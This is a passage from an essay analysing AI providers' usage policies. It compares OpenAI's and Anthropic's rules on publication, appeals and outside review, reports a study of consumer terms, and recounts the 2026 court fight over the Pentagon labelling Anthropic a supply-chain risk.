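4. **Equal application.** Would the provider have closed a large customer's account for the same thing?
5. **A working appeal.** Will somebody else reconsider the decision, and do such appeals ever succeed?
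6. **Outside review.** Does anyone independent check that the provider follows its own rules?

The two companies' documents compare as follows:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Public, with a link to the previous version | Public, with an archive back to September 2023 |
| Stable wording | Roughly yearly revisions; 30 days' notice in 2026, but no guaranteed minimum | Roughly yearly revisions; 35 days' notice in 2026, but no guaranteed minimum |
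| Stated reasons | A sentence or two for each group of rules | A purpose for the high-risk requirements, but little explanation of most bans |
| Equal application | Case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners" | Tailored terms for "certain governmental customers" |
| A working appeal | The policy promises one, but OpenAI publishes no worldwide results | The policy does not mention one, but Anthropic offers a form and publishes totals |
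| Outside review | The policy provides for none and bans "unsolicited safety testing" | The policy provides for none and bans bypassing guardrails without authorisation |

Both companies do best on publication and worst on outside review. A researcher who wanted to test whether OpenAI's safeguards stop an agent from hacking would need the company's permission, so OpenAI can choose who checks its work. OpenAI has a good reason to ban unapproved tests, since criminals could otherwise describe their attacks as research. A standing permission for registered researchers would solve most of that problem.

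The criteria mainly protect customers. Job applicants whom an agent rejects never agreed to the usage policy, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy gives them a way to appeal. Anthropic requires the employer to tell applicants that it used AI, but OpenAI's usage policies contain no equivalent rule.

### Six services' terms from a consumer's position

Publishing the rules achieves little if customers can't work out what they have agreed to. When Pandit and colleagues read six AI services' terms as an EU consumer would encounter them, they had to go through 21 documents, even though they included a linked document only if the company said it was part of the terms.

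The two readers of each service's terms disagreed, or one found information the other had missed, in 86 of the 354 pairs of answers to the study's questions (about 24%). This figure understates how hard the terms were to read, because some questions only recorded details such as who was reading. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 24 of the discrepancies and Mistral's Le Chat for only 2, though part of that gap may be due to the readers, since different pairs read different services. The readers were researchers with a list of things to look for, so an ordinary subscriber would probably miss more.

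Pandit and colleagues also found that the terms favor the companies, which restrict what consumers may do with outputs but use both inputs and outputs for many purposes of their own. They conclude that consumers cannot meet some of their responsibilities without violating the terms. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing could create such a conflict. The owner of a Dot is responsible for what it does and might sensibly test it with a fake prompt injection before connecting it to an inbox, but that test could break the policy.

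The study does not cover business contracts or how companies enforce their terms. It recommends that authorities urgently strengthen consumer protection, which would help people who subscribe to agents more than it would help firms that build them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, challenged Anthropic's right to set any limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy looser than the public one. That policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is largely undisputed.

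In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

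On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

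The two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running there. The Pentagon at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases:

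| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Interim decision | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
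| Main decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term caused the exclusion, not its speech |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found little sign that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here."

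The appeals court in Washington held that a supplier could be a risk even without bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

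The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

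OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the excerpts OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and mostly restated limits from existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei dismissed the agreement's technical safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

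OpenAI's current usage policies require national-security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force, and prohibit mass domestic surveillance. As written, these policies are close to Anthropic's position. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted the government's existing rules as the basis for its contract, while Anthropic insisted on limits that applied even where the law allowed the use.

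### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but can't remove Amodei. Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had proposed the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception, which would be absurd during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

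Anthropic's best argument is that it knew better than the buyer what its product could safely do, and was describing those limits. A manufacturer can likewise state a ladder's weight limit without taking control of the building site. Anthropic can also argue that "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet considered AI. An agency might legally buy location records and then have thousands of agents combine them with public posts to profile every adult in a city, a task that would once have required too many analysts.

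Much of the disagreement disappears if the government decides how the military acts and each company decides what it will sell. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Hegseth himself told the company that he had many other vendors, so its refusal was hardly a veto. The Pentagon's case would be much stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same ban, because a few executives would then be setting defence policy.

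The six criteria apply to governments as well. Anthropic had told the Pentagon its two limits and explained them at length. Hegseth announced the designation before his department had written down its reasons, and Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it had sued.

### Exceptions for governments and partners

Treating governments differently can be reasonable because they have unique legal powers, such as an intelligence service's authority to break into foreign networks, which private companies usually lack. But a company that grants such exceptions must also decide which governments qualify. Anthropic says it considers a customer's "public mission and legal authorities", but an authoritarian state's secret police has both. OpenAI says it supports uses that strengthen democratic governance, which is a better test but still leaves a company making something like foreign policy.

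OpenAI's power is broader because it can exempt any partner, including a private one. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and each exception covers only the approved use. But the policy doesn't list the restrictions OpenAI might waive. Under the current wording, OpenAI could let one large insurer pay claims without human review while its smaller competitors had to hire reviewers.

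Neither usage policy commits the provider to disclosing the exceptions it grants. A provider could publish how many exceptions it had granted, which rules it had waived, for what kind of customer and until when, without naming anyone. This would reveal little to an attacker and would let other customers ask for the same treatment.

### Rules that protect the provider from competition

OpenAI bans customers from using its models to help train "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers writing training tasks, grading another model's answers and choosing data, even if someone else does the training. A university would probably break the rule if it used GPT-6 Astra to grade the answers of a free assistant it was developing.

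OpenAI justifies the rule on safety grounds, because training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but it doesn't explain the rule's scope. The ban covers a rival's model with excellent safeguards but not a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI. A rule designed only for safety would depend on the new model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI also has an ordinary commercial reason to stop rivals from copying expensive work, and it would be more honest to give both reasons.

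Anthropic's version is shorter and, read literally, broader. It bans using outputs to train any AI model without authorisation, so a firm would need permission even to train a small email filter on Claude's labels. Because Anthropic decides who gets authorisation, it could approve harmless projects and refuse competitors.

Other rules for agents create similar conflicts of interest. Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions but kept covering its own Claude Code. OpenAI now requires model-access intermediaries to get its approval, and its usage policies give no criteria or deadline for this. Some of these intermediaries make it easy for customers to switch to a cheaper rival. Both decisions have plausible justifications, but a company that benefits from a restriction should have to provide more evidence for it than one that loses money by imposing it. By that standard, Anthropic's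 reasons for its two limits on the Pentagon are relatively easy to believe, since the limits put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

### Three views of private rules

Some people think providers' rules are legitimate simply because providers own the service. Providers pay for the computers and may face lawsuits if an agent causes harm, and customers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. This argument is persuasive when a firm can easily switch models. It is less persuasive when the alternatives have similar terms, and nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on three companies. Pandit and colleagues' results also suggest that many customers do not really know what they have accepted.

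Others defend private rules as a temporary substitute for law. Anthropic could write requirements for robots in months, whereas a legislature might need years, and people at risk of injury in the meantime need protection, whoever writes the rule. But a company can drop a protection without a vote, as Anthropic did when it stopped requiring reviewers for internal hiring tools in 2025. A provider that takes this view seriously should support legislation to replace its rules, even if it would have written that legislation differently.

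Critics reply that a few companies should not decide who may use agents. As agents become common in business, losing access to the main providers could ruin a firm. One remedy would be to treat providers like telephone companies, which generally have to serve everyone on equal terms. That would protect unpopular customers, but a strict version would also make it harder to cut off a suspected criminal before a court had ruled. When the Pentagon, the most powerful customer in the country, demanded all lawful uses, it was in effect demanding this kind of service.

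Each view fits some rules better than others. A provider needs little justification to refuse a stranger access to a hacking model, because the potential harm is enormous and most people can do without one. Banning a business from every agent the provider offers needs much more justification, and the provider should give that business reasons and a real chance to appeal. Bans on helping rivals are the hardest to defend as protecting the public.

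### Independent appeals, consultation and data

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appeal body | The provider judges its own mistakes | It can hear only a small share of cases |
| User consultation | Rules are unclear or impractical | Large customers have the most time to respond |
| Published enforcement data | Outsiders can't detect unequal treatment | It does nothing for a customer who has already lost access |

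The best-known independent appeal body is Meta's Oversight Board. Meta pays for it through a trust and must follow its decisions on individual posts, but can reject its advice on policy. EU law also lets users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. That right was designed for services such as social networks and probably would not help a developer banned from an API.

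An AI provider's appeal body would be overwhelmed if it tried to hear every appeal. Anthropic turned down roughly 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, so a panel that decided 1,000 cases in that time would reach fewer than one in 300. It could achieve more by choosing some cases at random, as an auditor would, and pressing Anthropic to fix the causes of common mistakes. It could spend the rest of its time on businesses that had lost a service they depended on. Its members would need access to confidential detection methods, and they would sometimes have to give vague reasons to avoid showing criminals how to evade detection.

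Consultation is cheaper. US government agencies normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. If Anthropic had done this in 2026, an insurer could have asked whether an agent may deduct a policyholder's excess, and a warehouse could have explained why 35 days was too short to install a speed controller. A provider should also ask affected people who are not customers, such as job applicants, since they are unlikely to read a draft usage policy unprompted.

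Publishing better data should come first, because an appeal body and the people answering a consultation would both need it. The most useful figures would be bans broken down by reason and customer size, and the number of applicants each trusted-access programme rejected. If the figures showed that a provider rejected 40% of lone penetration testers but only 2% of banks, the provider would at least have to explain the difference.

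None of these remedies would have resolved the Pentagon dispute, because the Pentagon objected to the rule itself, not to how Anthropic enforced it. Congress could settle much of that argument by passing a law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Suppliers would then have less reason to write their own limits and could more safely agree to "all lawful uses."
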